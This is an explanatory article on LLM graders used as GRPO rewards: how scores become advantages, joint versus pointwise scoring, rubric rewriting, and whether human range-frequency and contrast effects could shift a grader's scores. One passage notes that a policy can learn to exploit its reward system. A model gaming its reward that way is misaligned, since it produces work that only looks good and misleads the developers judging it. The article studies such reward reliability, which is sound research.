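# Context and range effects in language model graders used as reward signals

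## How a language model's scores become a training reward

A language model grader, or judge, is a language model that scores the output of another model. Developers use graders to compare finished systems and to train models. In training, a program treats each score as a reward and adjusts the model that wrote the response so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Graders are most useful for tasks such as writing and roleplay, where no answer key or test program can determine whether a response is good.

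Human graders judge an item partly against the other items they have seen. A teacher may give the same essay a lower mark after three excellent essays than after three weak ones. Psychologists call this a context effect, and use the term range effect when the distance between the best and worst items affects the judgment. If language model graders behave similarly, the reward for a response depends partly on the other responses the grader has seen. This could matter a good deal in training, because those responses keep changing as the model learns.

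### From scores to an update

The model in training is the policy. For any prompt it assigns probabilities to possible responses, and training changes those probabilities. Many developers do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round has four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to one prompt. Together they form a response group.
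2. The grader scores each response, and the score becomes its reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes an advantage, a number for how strongly to encourage or discourage that response.
4. The program changes the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative one less so.

The next round starts with fresh responses from the updated policy. The group size, meaning the number of responses sampled per question, varies between training runs. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which applied GRPO to a much larger reasoning model, used 16 for each of 32 questions, or 512 responses per step.

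For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is the baseline, the score that counts as ordinary for this prompt. Older methods train a second network to predict this baseline. GRPO estimates it from the group instead, which saves memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) explains that this also avoids the errors of a badly trained predictor. The divisor is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread.

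The manual for OpenPipe's *RULER*, a tool that turns a grader's scores into GRPO rewards, illustrates the arithmetic with three attempts at a joke about computers. In the sample output, the grader gives 0.9 to a joke about computers that crash at parties, 0.5 to a one-word pun and 0.1 to an irrelevant fact about the colour of the sky. The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.33.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
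|---|---|---|---|
| Party joke | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.22 |
| Pun | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fact about the sky | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.22 |

The program would make the party joke more likely and the irrelevant fact less likely, and would leave the pun's probability unchanged. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G gives a standard deviation of 0.4 here and advantages of +1, 0 and −1. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation at all. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a popular training library, describes a setting that turns this division off because it may introduce a bias tied to the question's difficulty. When all the responses to a question get nearly the same score, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it inflates small differences.

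Changing the score of a single response can change what the policy learns under GRPO even if the ranking stays the same, so OpenPipe's statement that only the relative ranking of the scores matters is slightly too strong. If the grader had given the pun 0.8, the order of the three responses would be the same, but the mean would rise to 0.6. The advantages would become +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40, and the program would now encourage the pun.

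The update gives every token (a word or part of a word) the advantage of its response. To limit how much the policy changes, the program stops rewarding further movement once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, typically 20 percent up in a good response or 20 percent down in a poor one. It also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model.

When every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. A grader can also fail this way when its score is only part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge score that is constant within a group adds no ranking of its own to a reward that also depends on whether the answer works. Developers call it saturation when nearly all responses receive the same score, usually the highest, and they encounter it in real training runs.

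### Scoring formats

*JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of grader. A prompted judge is a general language model that receives written instructions and criteria. A reward model is a network trained on preference data to output a number, usually with no explanation. Either kind can work in several formats.

In pointwise scoring, the grader reads one response in a fresh prompt and scores it. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to train models for writing and roleplay. Each component of its reward evaluates a single response, and GRPO compares the group's rewards only afterwards, when it computes the advantages. In pairwise scoring, the grader reads two responses and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In joint scoring, it reads several responses in one prompt and scores each. Listwise ranking is similar, but the grader returns only an order.

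RULER scores responses jointly inside a training loop. It collects all the responses to one prompt, removes the text they share at the beginning, and sends them to the grader in a single call. The grader scores each response from 0 to 1, and GRPO uses these scores directly as rewards. OpenPipe recommends four to eight responses per group and warns that very large groups can confuse the grader. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents the AgentTune library, which has settings for both joint and separate scoring. Its "relative" mode puts all the responses in one prompt and enforces a strict ranking, while its "absolute" mode scores each response alone. AgentTune's developers intend the grader mainly for evaluation after training, since calling a hosted grader for every response would slow the training loop.

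Developers have a good reason to let graders compare items instead of scoring them. In an experiment in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judge models, Flash and Flash-Lite, picked the better of two items more accurately when they compared or ranked than when they scored. Flash's scores clustered near the ends of the scale, with 731 descriptions at 9 and 274 at 0, so half of the pairs built from those scores were ties, while its rankings tied in 2.7 percent of cases. Accuracy was modest in every format, partly because the hand-written reward used as ground truth did not quite match the goal the judges were given.

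In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar case from the training side. They argue that scoring responses in isolation can put them in the wrong order, and they train a model to rank several responses together. When a group is too big to rank at once, they split it into subgroups and rank each separately. Neither study examines whether the same response would be judged differently alongside different responses, which is possible when a grader compares them.

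### How other responses can reach the grader

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone puts it into the prompt or into the weights. Consider a pointwise grader with fixed weights, fixed instructions and a fresh prompt for every response. Its score s for response y to prompt x is a draw from the distribution

$$p_\varphi(s \mid \text{instructions}, x, y)$$

where φ stands for the grader's weights. Two draws may differ, since graders often generate their output with some randomness. But the policy's weights appear nowhere in the expression. However much the policy has improved, a given text faces the same distribution of scores at step 1,000 as at step 1. A human examiner who still remembers the morning's essays in the afternoon is in a different position.

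The policy's other responses can therefore affect the score of a text only by a route that someone has built into the system. Some routes run through the judgment context, which is everything the grader can read besides the response and its instructions:

- The same prompt. In joint and pairwise scoring the grader reads the competing responses next to the one it scores.
- A running conversation. The program grades one response after another in a single chat, and the earlier responses and verdicts stay in view.
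- Displayed scores. The prompt reports marks from earlier gradings, with or without the responses that earned them.
- Scored examples or a comparison response. These affect every score they accompany, but they carry changes in the policy only if the program refreshes them from the policy's recent output.

Other routes change the grader or its instructions:

- Retraining. Developers update the grader's weights on responses from the policy.
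- A rewritten rubric. The rubric is the list of criteria the grader applies, and someone, often another language model, revises it in the light of what the policy now produces.

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, describes a version of the loop in which developers also retrain the reward model. They build new training data for it from the policy's samples, mix in 10 percent of older data, and train the policy further on the updated reward model's scores. *ARCO* (2026) links the training of the two models more closely. The policy and the model that produces the rubric scores learn from the same batch of agent runs, after a few opening passes in which the policy is rewarded only for the final outcome.

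Rubric rewriting has become common in 2026. In EvoRS, a language model agent examines the policy's responses and their scores every five training steps. It may then propose new criteria or new ways of scoring or combining scores, and the reward system stays fixed until the next revision. *LegalEvolver* (2026), on predicting court judgments, also alternates between training the policy under fixed rubrics and revising the rubrics with material from the updated policy's searches. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) freezes the judge and trains only the model that writes the rubrics. Scores can still shift when the judge is frozen, because the same text can earn a different score under a different rubric.

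All of these changes are deliberate. Li and colleagues argue that a reward system that works for the initial policy becomes unreliable as the policy learns to exploit it or as scores bunch together, so the system has to change during training. Changing it may well improve the training signal, but a score of 0.7 from one stage may not mean the same thing as a 0.7 from another. These designs show that the policy can influence the grader in working systems, but not how much context alone would change a score.

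### Grader shift and changed outputs

A grader shift is a change in the score of the same text caused by a change in the context or the grader. The average score can also rise because the responses improve, and the usual training log does not show which of the two happened. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average reward and the average standard deviation of rewards within groups among the logged quantities. Both are calculated from the responses the policy wrote at that step.

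The average reward can rise because the policy has changed or because the grader has. Suppose a policy gives brief answers that score 0.4 and thorough answers that score 0.8. At first it produces them equally often, so the average reward is 0.6. A few hundred steps later, the average is 0.7. The policy may now write thorough answers three times out of four, with each kind scoring as before. Or the policy may not have changed, and a revised rubric may have made the grader more generous, so that brief answers score 0.5 and thorough ones 0.9. The average reward alone can't distinguish these cases, but regrading an old brief answer would, since it would score 0.4 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

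Both things can happen at once, and a little algebra separates them. Let π₀(y) and π₁(y) be the probability of response y at the earlier and the later step, and let g₀(y) and g₁(y) be the average score that y receives under the grader and the contexts in use at each. The change in average reward is then

$$\sum_y \left[\pi_1(y)-\pi_0(y)\right] g_0(y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_1(y)\left[g_1(y)-g_0(y)\right]$$

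The first sum is the effect of changed outputs at the old scores, and the second is the grader shift. The two can cancel. If the share of thorough answers rises to three quarters while every score drops by 0.1, the average stays at 0.6, and neither change is visible in the logged average. A grader that scored each response relative to its neighbours could produce such a plateau, because the neighbours would improve along with the policy. Range-frequency theory, a psychological account in which a rating depends on an item's position and rank among the items around it, predicts a similar effect in human raters.

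Companies that monitor finished products face the same ambiguity. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a team that sees the average score from its judge fall and must decide whether the product got worse or the judge changed, perhaps because the supplier replaced the underlying model without notice. Li's remedy is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items. Because the items stay the same, only a change in the judge can move their scores beyond chance.

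During training, regrading a saved response can reveal a change in the grader only if the context of each grading also stays the same. When the program grades the response alone, a change in its score can show that the grader was retrained or its rubric rewritten. But when the program grades it in a joint prompt with the policy's latest responses, its score might drop because those other responses are different, even though the grader's weights and instructions haven't changed.

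An experiment can test whether a response's score depends on the other responses graded with it. A grader with fixed weights and instructions scores the same response many times, sometimes among weak responses and sometimes among strong ones, and the experimenter measures how much the average score differs and in which direction. A similar test is possible during a training run. The grader scores responses saved from the first steps again later, among the responses the policy writes by then, to check whether they still receive their original scores.

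## The range-frequency theory of judgment

Psychologists have run this kind of experiment on people for decades. Range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci of the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 1963 and 1965, accounts for many of the results.

### Range and frequency

The theory assumes that a judge follows two principles at once. Under the range principle, the judge divides the range of quality from the worst item to the best into equal parts, so each category of a five-point scale covers a fifth of that range. Under the frequency principle, the judge uses every category equally often, so each receives a fifth of the items. The two principles lead to the same ratings when items are evenly spaced, but they conflict when items bunch together, and the rating is then a compromise.

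Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the compromise as a weighted average of a range value R and a frequency value F:

$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i$$

The usual formulas for the two values are

$$R_i = \frac{S_i - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad F_i = \frac{\text{rank}_i - 1}{n-1}$$

Here S is the quality of an item as the judge perceives it, n is the number of items in the context, and items are ranked from 1 (worst) to n (best). Both values and the judgment J run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rating is 1 + 9J.

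The range weight w says how much the range value counts. At w = 1 only the item's position between the end points matters, and at w = 0 only its rank does. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, cite a review that puts the weight at about 0.5 in typical experiments. (They attach w to the frequency value instead, which makes no difference at 0.5.)

Suppose a judge with w = 0.5 rates an item of quality 5 in two contexts. In both, the worst item has quality 2 and the best has quality 10.

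| | Context {2, 3, 4, 5, 10} | Context {2, 5, 8, 9, 10} |
|---|---|---|
| Range value | 3/8 = 0.375 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Frequency value | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Judgment J | 0.5625 | 0.3125 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 6.1 | 3.8 |

The item loses more than two points because it drops from second best to second worst. This is a contrast effect, since the rating moves away from the quality of the surrounding items. A judge with w = 1 would have rated it 4.4 both times.

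Within a single context, a better item always gets a higher rating because its range value and frequency value are both higher. Context therefore changes the ratings and the gaps between them, but not the order of the items.

### Why the average rating depends on skew

Although the item of quality 5 does worse in the second context, the average rating of all five items rises from 4.8 to about 6.0. A short derivation explains why. If no two items tie, the frequency values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they always average 0.5. The range values average 0.5 only when the mean quality equals the midpoint M between the worst item and the best. The average judgment is therefore

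$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + w\,\frac{\bar{S} - M}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

The average rating is high when the set of items is negatively skewed, meaning that most items lie near the top of the range and a few lie far below. It is low when the set is positively skewed, with most items near the bottom and a few far above.

Parducci tested this in 1968 with a card game. On each trial the participant turned over one of three cards, won the number of cents printed on it, and rated how satisfying the win was from 1 to 7. All three cards had the same value, so the choice made no difference. The first group won between 1 and 21 cents, with the larger amounts more common. The second group won between 7 and 27 cents, with the smaller amounts more common. Both groups averaged 14 cents per trial. With w = 0.5, the formula predicts average ratings of 4.5 for the first group and 3.5 for the second. The observed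 averages were 4.5 and 3.4, and none of the 30 people in the second group averaged as high as 4.5.

Parducci also collects ten comparisons from experiments with money, squares, dots, sweet drinks, numbers and faces. In all ten, the average rating was higher under negative skew, by 6 to 28 percent of the scale, while the rating of an item near the middle of the range was lower, by 11 to 42 percent. Parducci wrote or co-wrote the studies behind nine of the comparisons, so they are not independent replications.

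Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, repeated the card game with 40 students. Each student saw a chart of the payments to come, then turned over 69 cards and rated each payment. After Tripp and Brown dropped three students whose ratings barely followed the payments, the average rating was 4.49 for negative skew and 3.77 for positive skew, although both groups received the same total. They also fitted the theory to each student separately, which Parducci hadn't done. The full theory best described 21 students, while range alone was enough for eight and rank alone for another eight. The average rating of many judges can therefore follow the formula even if many of them use only range or only rank.

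When Tripp and Brown asked the students to rate the whole outcome, the difference disappeared, with averages of 4.91 and 4.93. All the students received five candies at the end, so they may have been rating the candies. In a second experiment, 84 students received money and gave a single rating after the last payment. Negative skew raised overall satisfaction to 5.31, compared with 4.29 for positive skew.

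Adding a better top item can lower the average rating. In Parducci's hypothetical example, half of the 21-cent wins in the negatively skewed game become 30-cent wins. Participants would earn more, but the predicted average rating would drop from 4.5 to 4.0 because the 21-cent wins would no longer be at the top of the range.

### What counts as the context

The formulas treat the context as a known list of items, but people also bring earlier experience to the task, which psychologists call the residual context. Birnbaum and Rouvere asked people to rate how satisfied they would be with salaries between $40,000 and $52,000. Full-time workers who earned more than $52,000 gave these salaries lower ratings than those who earned less. Birnbaum and Rouvere used the theory to estimate which salaries each group would have placed at the ends of the scale. The estimated ends were about $27,000 and $58,000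 for workers earning under $40,000, and about $39,000 and $69,000 for those earning $85,000 or more. These estimates depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of remembered salaries, and some lie outside the range that people rated.

A judge's beliefs about items it has not seen can also affect its judgments. In *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* (Brown, Wood and colleagues, 2014), students described what they thought happened at other universities. Their satisfaction with their own university depended on where they believed it ranked, and those beliefs varied widely.

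People can quickly form a scale for new items. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, asked 27 people to sort whole numbers into five ordered categories. The numbers appeared one at a time, in nine blocks of 30, and each block drew on a different distribution. A display showed the running average and the count in each category. After five numbers, people were already using the categories differently for flat, bell-shaped and skewed distributions. The count in each category after ten numbers correlated with the final count at between 0.54 and 0.80. Some of that correlation is automatic because the final count includes the first ten numbers. In a further experiment, 26 people sorted arcs of a circle, and the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85.

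Zhang and colleagues conclude that people need about ten random observations to form five usable categories. One of several simple sorting rules they simulated took the highest and lowest of the first few numbers as the ends of the scale and spaced the categories evenly between them. With ten numbers, its errors in category size were about 50 percent larger than with the long-run values, and using twenty numbers helped little. But people rarely followed this rule. Many left categories empty in case more extreme numbers appeared, and in 137 of the 243 blocks of whole numbers, at least one category was still empty after ten trials.

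Ten items is close to the size of some response groups in GRPO. If a language model formed a scale as quickly as these participants did, a single group could determine much of that scale. But the displayed averages and counts helped the participants, and they sorted numbers and arcs, whose size is much easier to judge than the quality of an essay.

### Rival theories

Several other theories also predict contrast, so a fall in the rating of a fixed item doesn't by itself support range-frequency theory. The theories differ in which facts about the context they use.

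Parducci developed the theory as an alternative to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory. According to Helson, a judge combines all the relevant items, including remembered ones, into a weighted average and rates each new item by its distance from that average. In its simplest form,

$$J_i = k\,(S_i - \bar{S})$$

where k fits the result to the rating scale. Birnbaum and Rouvere describe a study from 1963 that fits this account well. Children of about ten put middle age at 36 on average, students put it at 41, and people in their seventies at 49, as they would if their own age entered the average.

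Adaptation-level theory also predicts the direction of change in the worked example. The mean quality of the context rises from 4.8 to 6.8, so an item of quality 5 goes from slightly above average to well below it. The card games are a better test because payments averaged the same in both groups. Distances from the average cancel out, so adaptation-level theory predicts equal average satisfaction, but the groups differed. The evidence against the theory is weaker at the level of individuals. A model that compared each payment with the mean described 16 of Tripp and Brown's 37 students better than range-frequency theory did.

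*Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1983) reports another problem for Helson's theory. In the study, 160 undergraduates rated hypothetical students from 1 to 9, most of them on the basis of two exam scores. Some judged a class with mostly low scores and others a class with mostly high scores, and 40 pairs of scores appeared in both. The same pair earned a higher rating in the low-scoring class, but the size of the shift depended on the scores, whereas it would have been constant if judges simply subtracted the class average. A difference on one exam mattered most when the other score was low in the low-scoring class, and when the other score was high in the high-scoring class. The frequency principle explains this pattern, because a given difference in scores moves a student past more classmates where scores are closely packed.

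Mellers and Birnbaum also estimated how good each exam score seemed to the judges before the judges turned their impressions into ratings. The estimates were almost identical in the two classes, so context seems to have changed how the judges used the scale rather than how they perceived the scores.

Perceptual estimates can show contrast as well. In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* (Ren, Wang and Zhang, 2018), 64 students each estimated the percentage of black or white dots in 693 displays. When low percentages were common, estimates were higher overall, as adaptation-level theory predicts. This result counts against a Bayesian account in which people correct a noisy impression toward the values they see most often, because such a correction would produce assimilation. A group that mostly saw very low and very high percentages overestimated small ones and underestimated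 large ones more strongly than a group that saw all percentages equally often. Adaptation-level theory predicts no difference between these groups, because the two sets of percentages had the same average. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to efficient coding, the idea that the brain represents common values most precisely. The frequency principle implies a similar distortion.

Decision by sampling, which Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006, uses only rank. The judge recalls a sample of comparable items and counts how many of them the new item beats, so J equals F. Since frequency values average 0.5 however skewed the distribution is, this theory can't explain the card games without an addition.

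Brown and colleagues separated the effects of rank and range in an experiment with 152 students. Each student rated eleven possible waiting times for feedback on coursework. Two of the lists had the same mean, shortest wait and longest wait, but the waits clustered in the middle of one list and toward the two ends of the other. A wait of 23 days was the second shortest in one list and the fifth shortest in the other. Students were less dissatisfied with it when it was the second shortest, which shows an effect of rank because both lists had the same range. Another pair of lists had equal means and opposite skew. Average dissatisfaction was higher when most waits lay near the long end of the range, which a theory based only on rank does not predict. Results were similar when students rated how interesting lecturers were and how easy staff were to contact.

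Brown and colleagues dispute that skew effects require a separate range principle, because their extended rank-only model also reproduces these effects. The experiments therefore rule out the simple version of decision by sampling but do not settle whether people compute a position between two end points.

In 2022, Wort, Walasek and Brown proposed inferred-distribution theory, another rank-based account of judgment. It assumes that people remember only the mean and end points of the context, imagine a bell curve that fits them, and rate an item by its rank on that curve. The arrangement of the items should therefore make no difference if the mean and end points stay the same. Brown and colleagues' feedback times already count against this prediction, because the clustered and spread-out lists had the same mean and end points.

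Birnbaum and Rouvere designed a more demanding test with salaries. They gave 325 people one of two lists of 22 salaries for the same job, each running from $40,000 to $52,000, and asked how happy they would be with each salary. Seven salaries appeared on both lists. The rest were spaced differently, so some of the shared salaries could rank higher on the first list and others on the second. A salary of $46,000 ranked ninth from the bottom on the first list, which had a mean of $45,700, and fourteenth on the second, which had a mean of $46,400. Any theory that compares salaries with the mean predicts an equal or lower rating for $46,000 on the second list. With w = 0.5, range-frequency theory predicts a higher one, about 4.4 compared with 3.6 on the first list.

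People did rate $46,000 higher on the second list. When Birnbaum and Rouvere plotted ratings against salary, the curves for the two lists crossed twice, near $44,000 and $48,000, as range-frequency theory and decision by sampling both predict. Adaptation-level theory, inferred-distribution theory and two other accounts based on summary statistics can't produce this double crossing. One of those accounts divides the distance from the mean by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards.

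The main analysis excluded 104 of the 325 people, including 34 who gave every salary the lowest rating and 14 who gave every salary the highest. Of those excluded, 64 came from the group with the first list and 40 from the group with the second, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random samples. That could easily raise or lower a whole curve, but it seems unlikely to make the curves cross twice in the predicted places.

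In another experiment, Birnbaum and Rouvere moved the end points of the list. This changed both the height and the slope of the curves, which decision by sampling does not explain. Of the six theories they compared, only range-frequency theory was consistent with both experiments. The theory needed revision in *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2025), where each person judged salaries in several contexts. Satisfaction then also depended on how badly underpaid someone would be compared with other underpaid workers, so Birnbaum and Rouvere had to add this to the model. Fairness between colleagues has no obvious counterpart in essay grading, so salary satisfaction is an imperfect guide to judgments of quality.

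### Predictions for a grader

All of this evidence comes from people, so the theory's predictions for language model graders are hypotheses, though they are precise enough to test. The figures below assume w = 0.5, a scale from 1 to 10 and a grader that compares each response only with the others in its context.

**End points.** When the best response improves, every response between the best and the worst loses points, even if the ranks stay the same. In the context {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, a response of quality 5 scores 7.8. If the best response improves from 6 to 10, that score drops to 6.1, and the gap between the responses of quality 4 and 5 shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.7. Scores between the best and the worst also fall when the worst response improves. In {2, 5, 8, 9, 10}, a response of quality 5 scores 3.8, but if the worst response improves from 2 to 4, the score falls to 2.9. A policy that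 stopped making its worst mistakes would therefore lower the scores of its mediocre responses.

If most responses become good while an occasional bad one remains, the context becomes negatively skewed. The average score rises, but a middling response saved from earlier scores lower than it did before. If every response improves by the same amount, each keeps its score, because its range and frequency values are unchanged.

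Adding responses to a group barely changes the scores if the mix of quality stays the same, but larger random groups tend to contain more extreme responses. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, four responses run from 2 to 8 on average and nineteen run from 0.5 to 9.5. A fairly good response is therefore usually closer to the top of the range in a small group than in a large one. With only two responses of different quality, the better one gets 10 and the worse one gets 1, however close they are. A single response has no range or rank, so its score must come from a residual context, such as what the grader learned in training.

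A strong residual context would weaken all of these effects. If the grader already has firm standards for excellent and terrible responses, a new group does not change the end points or the ranks very much.

Many of these predictions overlap with those of the rival theories. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter has to choose the contexts carefully. For a response of above-average quality, they predict the following changes in score:

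| Change in the other responses | Range-frequency | Adaptation level | Rank only | Inferred distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some overtake it, end points fixed | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| The best one improves, ranks fixed | Lower | Lower | Same | Lower |
| It gains rank, mean and end points fixed | Higher | Same | Higher | Same |

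## Context effects in human graders

Most graders assess work that is more complex than salaries or card winnings, often with written criteria, and their scores have consequences for somebody. Researchers have studied interviewers, medical examiners, essay raters and people who label search results. Earlier items affected later scores in most of these settings, sometimes through contrast and sometimes through assimilation.

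### Contrast in interviews and clinical assessment

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) analysed 29,466 interviews for a German study grant and 8,423 at a large consulting company. Each grant interviewer saw twelve candidates over two days and rated them from 1 to 10, where 8 or more was a vote to admit. Interviewers at the company usually saw three candidates a day and used a three-point scale. Candidates got their interviewers and time slots more or less at random, so strong candidates were not especially likely to follow weak ones.

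Nobody knows a candidate's true quality, so Radbruch and Schiprowski estimated it from two ratings by other evaluators, who had seen different people beforehand. A candidate's rating fell as the estimated quality of the interviewer's other candidates rose. In the grant interviews, the candidate immediately before had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate. An increase of one standard deviation in the previous candidate's quality lowered the next candidate's rating about a quarter as much as an equal drop in the next candidate's own quality did. At the company, the fraction was nearly half.

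A grant candidate was about 6 percentage points less likely to get a vote to admit if the previous candidate had got one, compared with an average of 37 percent. For job candidates at the company, the drop was 13 points, compared with an average of 31 percent. Although every candidate had three assessments, one more favourable vote for a preceding candidate still lowered a person's chance of admission or a job offer by about a fifth. In a 2021 version of the analysis, Radbruch and Schiprowski used a model of memory to estimate that about 15 percent of grant candidates would have received a different rating if interviewers had compared everyone with the same objective standard.

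In its simple form, range-frequency theory gives every item in the context equal weight. The interview results suggest that recent items should get more weight, at least when people judge from memory. They don't test the theory, because Radbruch and Schiprowski did not vary range and rank separately.

Kevin Eva, a professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and researchers at the University of Manchester ran an experiment that controlled what physicians who assess younger doctors saw first. According to UBC, the physicians graded videos in which the younger doctors followed scripts for good, borderline or poor performances. Twenty physicians first watched three good performances and 21 watched three poor ones. Both groups then graded the same three borderline videos on a six-point scale. The average grade was 2.7 after good performances and 3.4 after poor ones, and the 95 percent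 confidence interval for the difference was 0.28 to 1.07. The physicians who had seen good performances gave failing grades in 55 percent of their assessments, compared with 24 percent in the other group.

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reports a typical contrast effect of 0.6 standard deviations across three experiments. Contrast accounted for 24 percent of the variation in scores, more than the 18 percent explained by individual examiners' general strictness or leniency. Records from real assessments show a weaker pattern. *Are Examiners’ Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?* (Yeates, Moreau and Eva) examined a British clinical assessment and admission interviews at the University of Alberta, where correlations consistent with contrast explained between 5 and 11 percent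 of the variation.

Yeates and colleagues then looked for contrast in a real exam for third-year medical students at Keele University and did not find it. Examiners scored live students one after another, and 38 of them also scored videos placed between the live students. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.5 after comparatively strong students and 18.9 after comparatively weak ones, while contrast would have produced the opposite order. An effect of 0.6 standard deviations would be about 2.2 points here, and the confidence intervals (18.7 to 20.4 and 18.2 to 19.7) make an effect that large unlikely. The preceding students differed from the videos by only three or four points on average, which may have been too little to produce contrast. The examiners also had scoring prompts for each task and knew the correct diagnosis.

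The Keele examiners became stricter as the session went on. Videos averaged 19.9 points in the first eight positions and 18.6 in later ones. This shift in grading doesn't depend on the quality of the earlier videos.

### Assimilation in essays and search results

Early experiments with essays also found contrast effects. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) describes a 1975 experiment in which Hales and Tokar asked college students to grade mediocre essays that followed either good or poor ones. The students gave higher grades to the mediocre essays that followed poor ones.

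The paper's own data, from a 2011 English test that helped decide university admission in a Chinese province, show assimilation. Over five days, 88 raters gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 short essays on a 20-point scale. A computer distributed the essays randomly. The analysis used a cross-classified model, which treats each score as belonging both to an essay and to a rater, so a lenient rater's run of high scores doesn't by itself count as assimilation. The model controlled for each student's marks on other parts of the test and estimated how a score depended on the share of high scores (16 or more) among the rater's previous nine.

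An essay scored about 1.8 points higher (40 percent of a standard deviation) after nine high scores than after none, but runs of nine occurred in only 0.2 percent of cases. In a more ordinary comparison, an essay scored about 0.6 points higher (13 percent of a standard deviation) after four high scores than after one. Across the 88 raters, the effect of nine high scores rather than none ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 points, and seven raters showed no clear effect.

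Some of the apparent assimilation could have another cause, because the statistical model used the rater's earlier scores, not an independent measure of the earlier essays. The model also assumes that each rater's severity stayed constant over all five days. A rater who became lenient for an hour would give a run of high scores that looked like assimilation, even if no essay affected the next. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports that the errors of neighbouring scores were independent, which is evidence against such temporary changes in severity. But assimilation should also make neighbouring errors similar, so this result is hard to interpret.

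Other studies with similar methods have found effects in both directions. In 2011, Attali found assimilation among professional raters of a large standardized test. Damisch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the scores of successive gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics, after controlling for order of appearance. Ramineni used a method much like the Chinese study's and found contrast in a US medical licensing exam, so the method alone doesn't produce assimilation.

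Search companies employ people to label how well documents answer a query. *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) examines how the first documents people label influence their later labels. According to the summary in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), assessors who started with low-quality documents tended to give higher scores to the documents that followed, which is a contrast effect.

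Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, studied only the effect of the previous document. They chose three documents for each of 400 Bing queries and had 220 assessors label documents as Bad, Good or Perfect. One group labelled the third document without seeing the others, and two more groups labelled it immediately after one of the others. After labelling a document Good or Perfect, assessors most often gave a relevant document the same label. After a Bad document, they chose Bad less often than assessors who had seen nothing beforehand.

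The effect that Shokouhi and colleagues call anchoring is better described as assimilation after relevant documents and contrast after irrelevant ones. The assessors had seen no number to anchor on, only a document that they then labelled themselves. The assimilation may be partly an artefact, because the analysis grouped cases by the label the assessor had given the first document, and a lenient assessor is more likely to label both documents Perfect.

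Labels can also vary for reasons other than the neighbouring items. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) also found effects of fatigue, time of day and switching between tasks in a large crowdsourcing operation.

### Anchoring on a displayed number

An irrelevant number can influence a judgment, even if the number is completely random (Simply Psychology, *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*). In their best-known demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65.

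Many later experiments have found anchoring, though often with numbers that could be informative. Shokouhi and colleagues cite Northcraft and Neale, who showed that the listed price of a house affects how much people, including experts, will pay for it. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with 36 samples of participants, found strong anchoring on all four estimation questions. But the participants learned, for example, that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles or less than 6,000. These true statements give a hint about the answer, so the results are weaker evidence that a random number influences estimates.

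Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the initial number, move toward a plausible answer and stop too soon. This fits well with another of their experiments, in which people had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the sequence began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. People presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result by too little. Some psychologists add that stopping early can be sensible when time is limited, since further adjustment takes effort and may improve the answer only slightly.

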